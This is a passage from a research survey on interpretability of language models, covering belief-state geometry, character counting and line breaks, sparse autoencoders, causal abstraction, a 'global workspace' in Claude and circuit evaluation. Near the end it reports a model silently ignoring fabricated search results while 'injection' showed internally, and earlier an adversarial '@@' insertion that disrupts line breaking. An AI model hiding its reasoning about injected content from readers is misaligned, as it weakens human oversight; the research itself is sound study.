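The projected activations closely reproduced the fractal, which became clearer during training. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the middle of the triangle, so it cannot produce the fractal from just any activations.

An accurate model must carry this information in some form, so the informative result is that a linear map can recover it. This was not guaranteed, because a hand-built transformer solves a related task perfectly without arranging the beliefs linearly. Mess3 is a weak test of whether the model represents beliefs, because its next-token probabilities determine the belief.

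A process called RRXOR (two random digits, then their exclusive or) is a better test, since many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) far better than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The team could not find this geometry in any single layer and recovered it only by joining the activations of all layers. The theory allows the geometry to be spread across layers, which makes the theory harder to refute.

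In a later paper, *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues in the same group compared two possible geometries. They ran five independent processes at once and combined their outputs into a single token, so the text did not show that there were five. Each process has a three-dimensional state. Tracking every combination of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. During training, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the activations fell to about 10. It would have been 135 if the model had tracked every combination.

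The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for all 242. But a model with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so lack of space is an unlikely explanation. Transformers also began with separate representations when the processes were not fully separable, which made their predictions worse. They added dimensions only later in training.

### Counting characters in a line

Text often has a maximum line width, and a model that continues it has to predict where each line breaks. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, ending with "also called". A short word like "tin" would fit, but the next word is "aluminum", which is too long, so the model should start a new line. Its input consists only of tokens, without their lengths in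 characters.

The average residual stream activations for each number of characters so far, from 1 to 150, form a curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. In three of these dimensions, the curve looks like a helix. A smooth curve or surface like this is called a manifold. A linear probe could still predict the count from the residual stream with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line. Fitting 150 counts along a straight line would need either very large activations or very small gaps between neighbours, whereas a winding curve can keep them apart at a similar distance from the origin.

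The curve also makes it easier to detect the end of the line. The model represents the line width on a similar curve, and certain attention heads, which the team calls boundary heads, rotate one curve relative to the other. In a simplified version with both curves as circles, let $\theta_i$ be the angle for count *i*, $\theta_k$ the angle for width *k*, and φ the rotation. The head's attention score is then proportional to

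$$\cos(\theta_i + \varphi - \theta_k)$$

If each character takes up 2° and φ is 10°, the score peaks when five characters remain, whatever the width. If both numbers were on straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product would have no such peak.

A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different rotations together give a precise estimate. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, a boundary in three dimensions ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time, so it captures much but not all of the decision.

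### What sparse autoencoders make of a curve

Gurnee and colleagues first found the curve through features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten features cover the counts from 1 to 150, each active over its own range, with two or three active at a time. Together they reconstruct the curve well, apart from slight kinks. The features and the curve therefore describe the same thing, but the features break one rotation into many interactions, which Gurnee and colleagues call a "complexity tax".

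Researchers who read features one at a time can miss a shape altogether. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". None of the 23 SAE features that reconstruct the curve has a label that mentions rhyme. Their labels describe other things, such as words beginning with "Hor", the word "correlation" and human evolutionary history.

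*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026; summarised in Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*) examines the problem more generally. On artificial data with known shapes, an SAE could give every point its own feature or describe the whole shape with a few shared features, like coordinates. On real activations, the team found a mixture in which features cover overlapping regions of different sizes. On a temperature curve, for example, one feature covers cold weather and another covers extreme heat.

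The team then grouped features by how their activations depended on one another, and plotted the activations in the space that each group spans. This recovered several shapes in Llama 3.1 8B that no one had specified in advance. So SAEs capture manifolds, but only in pieces that researchers must reassemble. A circuit graph with dozens of feature nodes may therefore represent a single smooth operation. The lookup table for adding last digits may be an example.

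### What would refute the geometric account

The claim that a model's computation is geometric has almost no content alone, because any set of activation vectors has some shape. Even a striking shape may reveal little about what the model is computing. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracted to its neighbours and repelled by the rest, and got the same kind of rippling curve. So we should expect ripples whenever a model packs many ordered values into a few dimensions, regardless of how it uses them.

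To test a strong version of the geometric account, researchers have to specify the shape, its number of dimensions and where in the model to look before they fit a regression. They should also predict how the output will change when the state moves from one point on the shape to another. The work on hidden Markov processes comes close to this standard. For Mess3, the account would fail if a model predicted almost perfectly but a regression on its final residual stream did no better on new inputs than one fitted to shuffled beliefs. For the five processes, it would fail if a model with room for 242 dimensions used close to that many. In both cases, it would also fail if replacing one belief with another left the model's predictions unchanged.

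Research on ordinary language models rarely meets the standard, because nobody knows the hidden process that generates ordinary text. Shai and colleagues also point out that the full space of beliefs about natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model would have to compress it in a way the theory does not yet specify. Goodfire argues that months form a circle because neighbouring months appear in similar contexts. This is a reasonable prediction about the shape, but it does not cover how the model uses it. Researchers found the curve for line position without having predicted it.

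### Whether the model uses the shape

A regression can find information that the model never uses. For example, Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle, but Feucht and colleagues found that it answers month questions by ordinary addition instead of moving around the circle.

The 2024 belief-state paper did not test whether its models use the geometry, but *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) did for a related case. It trained a transformer on the behaviour of two simulated agents that respond to each other, then replaced the model's belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced. This moved the model's predictions about 98% of the way to the ideal predictions for the new belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions, as expected if the model uses the whole space and not just a set of memorised points.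 The method did not work for every process tested, so being able to read a belief from the activations does not guarantee being able to control it.

Gurnee and colleagues ran similar tests on position within a line. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. Replacing its contents with the average for another position changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". This shows that the subspace affects line breaking, but the curve could still be incidental if the model uses only some of the subspace's directions.

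Comparing what happens when activations are moved along a curve and straight across it separates these possibilities better. Goodfire made this comparison in a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. Moving the activations along the curve for the car's position made the car travel smoothly over the hills. Moving them in a straight line between two positions produced garbled images or made the car jump. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues at Goodfire stress that the shape of a representation need not match the shape of the behaviour, but report that the two matched in their steering experiments. Steering Llama's addition, which needed greatly enlarged circles, was less convincing.

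The most informative test, and the least favourable, is in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026). Todd, Haklay and colleagues found a helix representing line position in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three dimensions that contain it greatly increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained two copies of the model using small sets of added weights, one on correct line breaks and the other only to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix.

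| Model | Fit to the ideal helix (R²) | Average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 | 13.5 |
| Trained on line breaks | 0.73 | 4.6 |
| Trained only on the shape | 0.93 | 7.3 |

Training on the shape alone nearly halved the error, which suggests that the helix is related to the task. But the model with the neatest helix was not the most accurate. Copying only the helix coordinates from either trained model into the original model lowered the error from 13.5 to just 12.9.

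Month questions gave the same pattern, with the circles for numbers in place of the helix. On questions that reach up to 95 months ahead, training on the shape raised accuracy from 36.3% to 73.3%, but copying the improved circles into the original model raised it only to 37.3%. Copying the 16 most-changed directions instead recovered most of the gain. Todd and colleagues see their results as support for the geometric accounts, but also conclude that the training has useful effects outside the shapes it targets. So the model seems to need the subspace, but the neater shape does not explain the better answers, and the directions that produce them lie partly outside the geometric description.

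### What a shape leaves unexplained

Even a shape that the model certainly uses shows only which states the model can be in, and different mechanisms could produce the same states. Shai and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they did not know whether their models contained anything like a circuit for Bayesian updating. Goodfire likewise calls finding shapes "only half the battle", because researchers also need to know what operations the model performs on them.

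In one case, the geometry helped researchers predict the circuit. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) compares attention with Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule processes the tokens in order, and each token's effect depends on the belief so far, whereas an attention head in the first layer reads all the earlier tokens at once and adds up their contributions. The team therefore predicted that attention would start from the belief of an observer who has seen no tokens and add a separate correction for each one. This produces a different fractal from the one Bayes' rule gives, and the team found it in the residual stream after the attention layer. The MLP block then transforms it into the Bayesian fractal.

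The theory also predicted the attention weights. In Mess3, let *x* be the probability of moving to each of the other two states. The influence of a token *n* steps back should then be proportional to

$$(1 - 3x)^n$$

When *x* is 0.15, each step back multiplies the influence by 0.55, and the trained head's attention weights closely followed this pattern. When *x* is 0.4, the factor is −0.2. At this value, the process usually leaves its current state, so evidence that it was in a state one step ago is evidence against it being there now. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head cannot produce the alternating signs, but two heads with opposite outputs can. Models with one head learned an incomplete shape and predicted less well, while models with two heads learned the predicted solution.

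This answers the objection well for one small family of processes. The predicted shape after attention closely matched the actual one when a state had about a 20% to 60% chance of emitting its own characteristic token, but the match gradually worsened outside that range. The team also did not work out how the MLP block bends one shape into the other, so the last step still has only a geometric description.

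The line-breaking study needed both approaches too. Gurnee and colleagues at first made little progress with probes and patching alone because they did not know which quantities to look for. They did not expect, for instance, that the model would store the line width only at the line breaks. They then used an attribution graph to find the right features and heads. From the geometry they could explain why the heads rotate the curves, and after finding one boundary head they correctly predicted that there would be others.

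They found a weakness in the mechanism by looking at the heads. Some of the heads that count characters normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but they also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to computer code. When they inserted "@@" into the prompt about aluminum without changing the length of the line, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break reliably. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that were very disruptive, including "@@", were mainly symbols used in code. The shape of the counting curve does not reveal this weakness because it does not show which tokens the heads treat as the start of a line.

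## Algorithms, workspaces and other higher-level descriptions

One can also describe a model by giving only the steps of its calculation, without mentioning heads, neurons or curves. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information: the problem it solves, the algorithm it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. All three descriptions can be true at once. When Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about months, for example, the problem concerns the calendar, the algorithm is addition, and the parts include the 28 neurons in layer 18. The algorithm here summarises the circuit. It would be a rival account only if it implied something about the parts that contradicts the circuit account, and checking this requires a way to translate between the two descriptions.

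### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction provides such a translation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for computing some from others. The algorithm abstracts the network if every intervention on the network has the same effect, once translated, as the matching intervention on the algorithm:

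$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, and $i$ is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps $i$ to an intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's state to values of the algorithm's variables.

The usual intervention, called an interchange intervention, sets a variable to the value it would have on a different input. In a network this is activation patching, but the algorithm now predicts what the output should become.

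Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. The hypothesis is that it first computes *x* + *y*, holds the result in a certain group of neurons, and then adds *z*. On the base input (2, 3, 4), the network answers 9. On the source input (5, 1, 7), *x* + *y* is 6. If the hypothesis is right, copying those neurons' activations from the source run into the base run should change the answer to 6 + 4 = 10. But an answer of 10 would also fit the hypothesis that the neurons hold *y* + *z*, since that sum is 8 on the source input and 2 + 8 = 10.

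| What the neurons hold | Output with source (5, 1, 7) | Output with source (5, 1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| *y* + *z* | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| *x* alone | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| The whole sum | 13 | 8 |
| Nothing the network uses | 9 | 9 |

Researchers therefore make many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If the network does this after 940 of 1,000 swaps, the accuracy is 94%.

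An abstraction can leave out parts of the network without contradicting a circuit that includes them. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a 13-unit network that takes two pairs of items and computes whether both pairs match or both differ. The algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results, and four of the network's units have no counterpart in it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise formally defines representations as abstractions of circuits. On that definition, a correct description of a model's internal states summarises its circuit and cannot conflict with it.

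### Searching for a variable

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. In a network trained on the matching-pairs task, researchers could not find groups of neurons that fitted the algorithm, but the algorithm did fit after they rotated the activations of a layer. They found the rotation with a method called distributed alignment search. An alignment map φ converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps the coordinates that should hold the variable, then converts everything back:

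$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\varphi(h_{\text{base}}),\ \varphi(h_{\text{source}}))\big)$$

Training adjusts φ to make the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. Researchers later cite this same agreement as evidence, although they measure it on new examples. Using it as evidence is reasonable if φ is too simple to perform the task itself.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

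Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that performs the task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
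- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

These are mild assumptions for a large language model, at least as approximations.

This is roughly because, if every input produces a distinct pattern of activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from that pattern. The map itself can then compute what the algorithm would output after the swap and choose activations that make the network output the same thing, so the network supplies little more than a record of its input.

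A small circuit described by Geiger and colleagues shows how a change of variables can add a missing step. The circuit compares the first pair of items, then computes the final answer directly from all four items, without comparing the second pair separately. But we can define a new variable that is true when the first comparison and the final answer agree. This variable always equals the missing comparison, so after the change of variables the circuit counts as implementing an algorithm that includes that comparison.

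Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice, using the IOI task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a complex map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training. Because the random models had not learned any algorithm, the map must have supplied it.

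The claim that a model implements some algorithm therefore has almost no content until someone specifies which maps are allowed. The problem is worse here than in the tiny exclusive-or network, where several algorithms fitted but many others did not.

### What the restrictions cost

The strictest rule allows no map and requires each variable to have its own neurons. It would have excluded the matching-pairs network, whose variables appear only after a rotation.

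Most researchers instead allow linear maps, usually rotations. In the IOI experiment, linear maps fitted the largest model well only once it had learned the task, as a good test should. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot give a formal reason for preferring linear maps. A linear map can also miss a variable that the model stores non-linearly, so a low score doesn't show that the algorithm is absent. This drawback may be modest for language models. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store variables non-linearly, but in 2025 they knew of no example in a large pretrained language model.

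Linear maps can also find variables that do not exist. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, consider a model with one direction that distinguishes sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated direction that makes the next verb plural. A linear map can tie the two together, so that swapping in a sentence about a woman pushes the activations towards a plural verb. The model would then appear to make verbs agree with gender. The team found such a map in Pythia 1B, although no competent model of English follows this rule. The map consisted of a rotation and a linear map on just two coordinates.

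The same thing happened with a more plausible variable than the gender rule, the carry in written addition. Adding 27 + 64 by hand requires carrying a one. If Llama 3.1 8B stores the carry, replacing it with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing carries, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that responded well to swaps. But deleting both of its dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a backup mechanism could explain this. However, they could also use the same information about carrying to change answers by amounts other than 10, which is much harder to reconcile with a real carry. The evidence that Llama adds remainders on several circles is another reason for doubt, since that method needs no carry.

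Another proposal is to report how accuracy rises as the map becomes more complex. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read information from activations, and never settled it.

Researchers can also require a map to work on new inputs. The complex map for IOI failed when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data, which suggests that the map had partly memorised the names. Geiger and colleagues make generalisation central to their reply. They accept that a network may implement an algorithm under a very complicated map, but deny that this necessarily explains much. An algorithm is a good explanation if it helps predict what the network will do in new cases. For instance, a network that really compares pairs should be able to compare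 pairs of unfamiliar symbols once it can recognise the symbols.

Applying this standard requires deciding which new cases the algorithm should cover. New examples of the same kind are not enough, because the parasitic maps also worked on test examples they had not been trained on. Agreement between the network and the algorithm also does not show where the computation happens, which a circuit claim has to specify. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the two can match exactly under interventions without this showing where the network represents each variable.

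### A workspace inside Claude

An algorithm usually describes one task, while the workspace account describes how a whole model is organised. The account comes from global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes that work largely separately, and that we become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude has something similar. In their account, Claude can report a small set of its internal representations and use them in flexible reasoning, while most of its processing bypasses them. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

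To find these representations, they looked for concepts that the model is disposed to put into words. A small change to the residual vector at one layer alters the final residual vector at the same token position and at later ones. A matrix called the Jacobian records how sensitive each entry of the final vector is to each entry of the earlier one. The team averaged these matrices over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

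$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

They then applied the average matrix to an activation $h$, followed by the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

The Jacobian lens gives every token a score for how strongly an activation disposes the model to produce that token, now or later, in an average context. For example, given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

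Each token has its own lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that combine a small number of these vectors, typically at most 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. They expected the J-space to have five properties if it worked like a workspace.

| Property | Example of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal report | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It says it was thinking of rugby |
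| Control on request | Ask it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" appears in the lens |
| Internal reasoning | Swap "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Flexible use | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about the capital, language and continent | All the answers change to match China |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" while the model works with a Spanish passage | It names French as the language, but continues the passage in Spanish |

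The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output, which partly guarantees the result for verbal report. The tests of the other four properties could more easily have failed.

The strongest evidence is on internal reasoning. For 90 questions with an unstated intermediate step, the team built a representation of the missing concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part carried only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the expected new answer 61% of the time. Swapping the outside part did so 28% of the time, and this fell to 6% when the team also held the relevant J-space values fixed.

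The results for flexible use are weaker. Across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps made the expected answer the most likely one, rising to 101 when the swap was made at double strength. The questions also name the country, so under any account, they should share at least an early representation of "France". The language test is more convincing because the passage never mentions Spanish.

### Removing the workspace

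The broadest test removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token position, across a band of layers. The team kept the vectors for words the model was about to output, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning and not just prevent it from answering.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained fluent and classified sentiment, judged grammar, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But with the widest band of layers removed, its accuracy on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. It also became worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at analogies, summaries, translation and writing sonnets.

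The division between routine and flexible tasks is less clear than this suggests. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't depend on the J-space. Yet the ablation also reduced performance on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, to below Haiku's level. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that a task could be defined as automatic if the model can still do it after the ablation. But that would make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the workspace.

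Three comparisons could have refuted the account, regardless of how one labels the tasks, if they had shown equal effects. Instead, the part of a concept inside the J-space affected answers more than the part outside it. The ablation damaged two-step reasoning more than ordinary text prediction. The swap from Spanish to French changed the model's answers about the language more readily than it changed the language of the continuation. A stronger test would use a list of tasks fixed beforehand, with a prediction for each.

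### Does a circuit account predict the same results?

The circuit account predicts some of these findings. Attribution graphs had already shown a model getting from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, so anyone who accepted that circuit would expect a change to the intermediate step to change the answer. But the general idea of a circuit doesn't imply that a small part of the activations, tied to single words, should have most of the effect, or that a model should process information one way in routine work and another way when someone asks about it.

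Line length illustrates the two routes. When the model continued a passage with short lines, no character counts appeared in the J-space, and swapping any counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the team asked the model for the length of a line, counts did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The character-counting curve and the workspace therefore describe different uses of the same information.

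The workspace account conflicts with a strong circuit account in which every task has its own separate parts, because changing a representation used for one task should then not affect the others in a consistent way. It is compatible with circuits that share parts, and at that level "workspace" is a summary of a circuit that serves many tasks. Some of the evidence for the workspace account is about circuits. MLP blocks amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and certain attention heads are especially good at copying these vectors between token positions. The model could report a concept inserted into its activations 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time after the top 1% of these heads were removed. Removing random heads from the same layers did not lower the rate.

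In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the neuronal version of the theory, compare Claude's workspace with the brain's. They call the discovery a landmark but list several differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, an event called ignition. The human workspace holds only a few items, while Claude's J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts. Loops between brain regions keep items active in the human workspace, and a transformer has no such loops within a forward pass.

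Gurnee and colleagues added experiments in response. They mixed the embeddings of two country names in different proportions and followed the result through the layers. The early layers reflected the mixture fairly smoothly, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activations switched sharply to one country or the other. They also found that the J-space had a smaller capacity than it seemed to. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any time.

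Another test draws on research on conditioning, in which people and animals seem to need conscious access to link two events separated by a delay. The test used sequences in which the first word determined the last. In preliminary results, removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words came in between, but not when the two words were adjacent. This is useful evidence because the theory predicted the result on a new task. The missing loops matter less here because they are evidence against a close resemblance to the brain, not against a shared workspace in the model.

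### Reasoning in the written text

All these accounts mainly describe what happens inside the model as it produces one token. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with more steps than the layers can handle has to continue across several tokens. Reasoning models do this by writing a chain of thought, often a long one, before they answer. Every new token can draw on the steps already written, so the text contains much of the process.

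The ablation experiments support this view. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, removing the J-space harmed performance much less when Claude wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them internally.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses the sentences of a chain of thought as its units. It estimates how much a sentence matters by comparing the final answers the model reaches when it continues from that sentence with those it reaches when it continues from a different one in its place. A circuit for a single forward pass is at most one part of an explanation of the chain of thought. It might show how the model reads an earlier result or chooses the next word, but not why the argument as a whole took one direction instead of another.

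The text also leaves out part of the process. Claude Opus 4.5 can calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, and the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent in that order through the layers. In another case, the model received fabricated search results and ignored them in its reply without mentioning any suspicion, though words such as "fake" and "injection" appeared in the lens.

Editing the text can distinguish the two kinds of explanation. Suppose a model writes 21 and then 42 as its working for that sum, and we change 42 to 52 before it gives the answer. It should answer 59 if it relies on the written step, but still answer 49 if it worked out the answer from the question without using the text.

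### When two descriptions compete

Two descriptions of a model compete only if both predict the outcome of some intervention and their predictions differ. If everything a higher-level description predicts also follows from the circuit, the higher-level description is a summary of the circuit.

The 2022 IOI work shows how to apply this. The three-step procedure and the circuit predict the same answers on ordinary sentences, but the circuit has separate signals for the repeated name and its position. If the procedure's record of the repeated name corresponds to the name signal alone, reversing only the position signal should leave the answer unchanged. Reversing it made GPT-2 small switch to the wrong name, so under this alignment the procedure is a rival to the circuit and is wrong.

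Someone could instead match the repeated name to both signals together. Reversing both did switch the answer, as the procedure predicts, but under this alignment the procedure makes no prediction about reversing only one, so it is a summary that omits some detail. Whether the two descriptions compete therefore depends on the alignment, which researchers have to fix before they see the result. If they can choose any alignment afterwards, they can make almost any algorithm fit the network, and no intervention could refute it.

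## Evidence that would separate the accounts

A result favours one account over another only if the two gave it different probabilities beforehand. For accounts *A* and *B*, Bayes' rule says

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{result})}{P(B \mid \text{result})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid A)}{P(\text{result} \mid B)}$$

Suppose someone considers the sparse and dense accounts of IOI equally likely, and a search then finds a small circuit with a faithfulness of 90%. The probability of this result is, say, 0.9 under the sparse account. It is also 0.9 under the dense account, under which the model contains many such circuits. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the high score leaves the odds even.

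If one account gives a result a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, observing the result shifts the odds fourfold in favor of the first, from 1:1 to 4:1. Failing to observe it shifts them from 1:1 to 1:4. Two such results would shift the odds sixteenfold only if they were independent, and two ablations of the same parts on the same prompts are not independent.

Faithfulness is also an unreliable way to choose between circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. One method's circuit had a perfect faithfulness score under zero ablation, though none of its top heads belong to the 2022 circuit. Another method found two-thirds of the 2022 heads, but its circuit scored 0.22.

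Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. Restoring some of the model's normal signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases, so the ablation partly caused the error. The circuit with the higher score was still the better one in most pairs, but Geng and colleagues also used a form of ablation to measure which circuit was better.

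### What each account predicts

Researchers have rarely written down predictions that would separate the accounts. The table lists the predictions that a strong version of each account would most naturally imply, with a dash where there are none.

| Account | Joint ablations | New input types | Model errors | Growth during training | Transfer to other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse circuit | Removing the circuit stops the task, and removing as many other parts does little | The same parts do the work | The circuit gives the same wrong answers | – | – |
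| Dense computation | Damage grows steadily with the number of parts removed | – | Any small circuit misses many errors | The work stays spread out | – |
| Heuristics | Only inputs that match the lost rules suffer | Failure where no rule applies | Wrong answers satisfy most of the same rules | Accuracy improves on one kind of input at a time | – |
| Geometry | Removing the subspace stops the task, whichever parts write to it | New inputs fall on the same shape | Wrong answers are neighbours on the shape | The shape becomes clearer as predictions improve | Models trained on the same data form the same shape |
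| Higher-level algorithm | – | Success on every input the algorithm covers | Errors occur where one step fails | Accuracy improves on all covered inputs together | – |

Four of the five accounts make no predictions about other models. A model can work through a small circuit, for instance, even if no other model has the same one. But an account that makes no prediction can still lose support relative to a rival that does. If a test has two possible outcomes, the account with no prediction should give each a probability of 0.5. Compared with that account, a rival that gave the actual outcome 0.8 gains by a factor of 1.6, while a rival that gave the actual outcome 0.2 loses by a factor of 2.5.

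### A circuit that shrinks during training

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested the claims in the column on growth. They tracked subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", through ten training runs of Pythia 410M and one of Pythia 1B. The 410M models' median accuracy was 96.9% by step 2,000 of 143,000 and fell to 91.7% by the end of training.

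The mechanism kept changing after the behaviour had settled. The number of neurons needed to control agreement at the subject generally fell until about halfway through training, although it rose again in two runs whose training had become unstable. The most important heads changed too. In Pythia 1B, two heads in layer 15 carried the subject's grammatical number at first, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important.

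The team then reduced Pythia 1B's final circuit to 18 neurons and that one head. Replacing the activations of these components with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the right verb. Copying in their activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number moved the preference 83% of the way to its value on that sentence. On sentences from Wikipedia, these figures were 73% and 82%, but the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb.

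For agreement, this counts against a dense account in which the computation stays spread out. It supports the sparse account, but less than it would have if that account had predicted the shrinkage. The team also did not look for a second circuit with different parts, and one of the layer 15 heads still carries some of the signal.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

If a circuit explains how a model chooses its answers, it should also reproduce the wrong ones. Faithfulness scores hardly test this when errors are rare. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 generated IOI sentences. A circuit that was always right would therefore agree with the model 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors.

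Zhang and colleagues measured agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers. These are the results under mean ablation:

| Source of the IOI circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, by hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning | About 260 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |
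| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |

Even a circuit with a fifth of the graph's edges fails to reproduce more than half of the model's errors, as a dense account would predict. But this could also happen because models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and then any small inaccuracy in the circuit can flip the choice. To check this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with right answers chosen by equally small margins. On hard science questions in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges was no worse at reproducing errors, matching 54.9% of them and 46.7% of the close right answers. On IOI, every circuit still reproduced errors less often than close right answers.

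The team then searched for heads that would restore the missing errors. They added 63 nodes to the 2022 circuit, each a head at one token position, which more than tripled its size. On new sentences, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure brought agreement on errors to a median of 29%. Raising the repeated name's score instead brought it to 20%, so the added heads do more than make the circuit worse at the task.

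Some of them carry information about the object being given. When the team replaced this information with its value for "snack", the circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences whose errors the additions had recovered. Nothing in the original explanation suggests that the choice between Mary and John depends on what John is giving.

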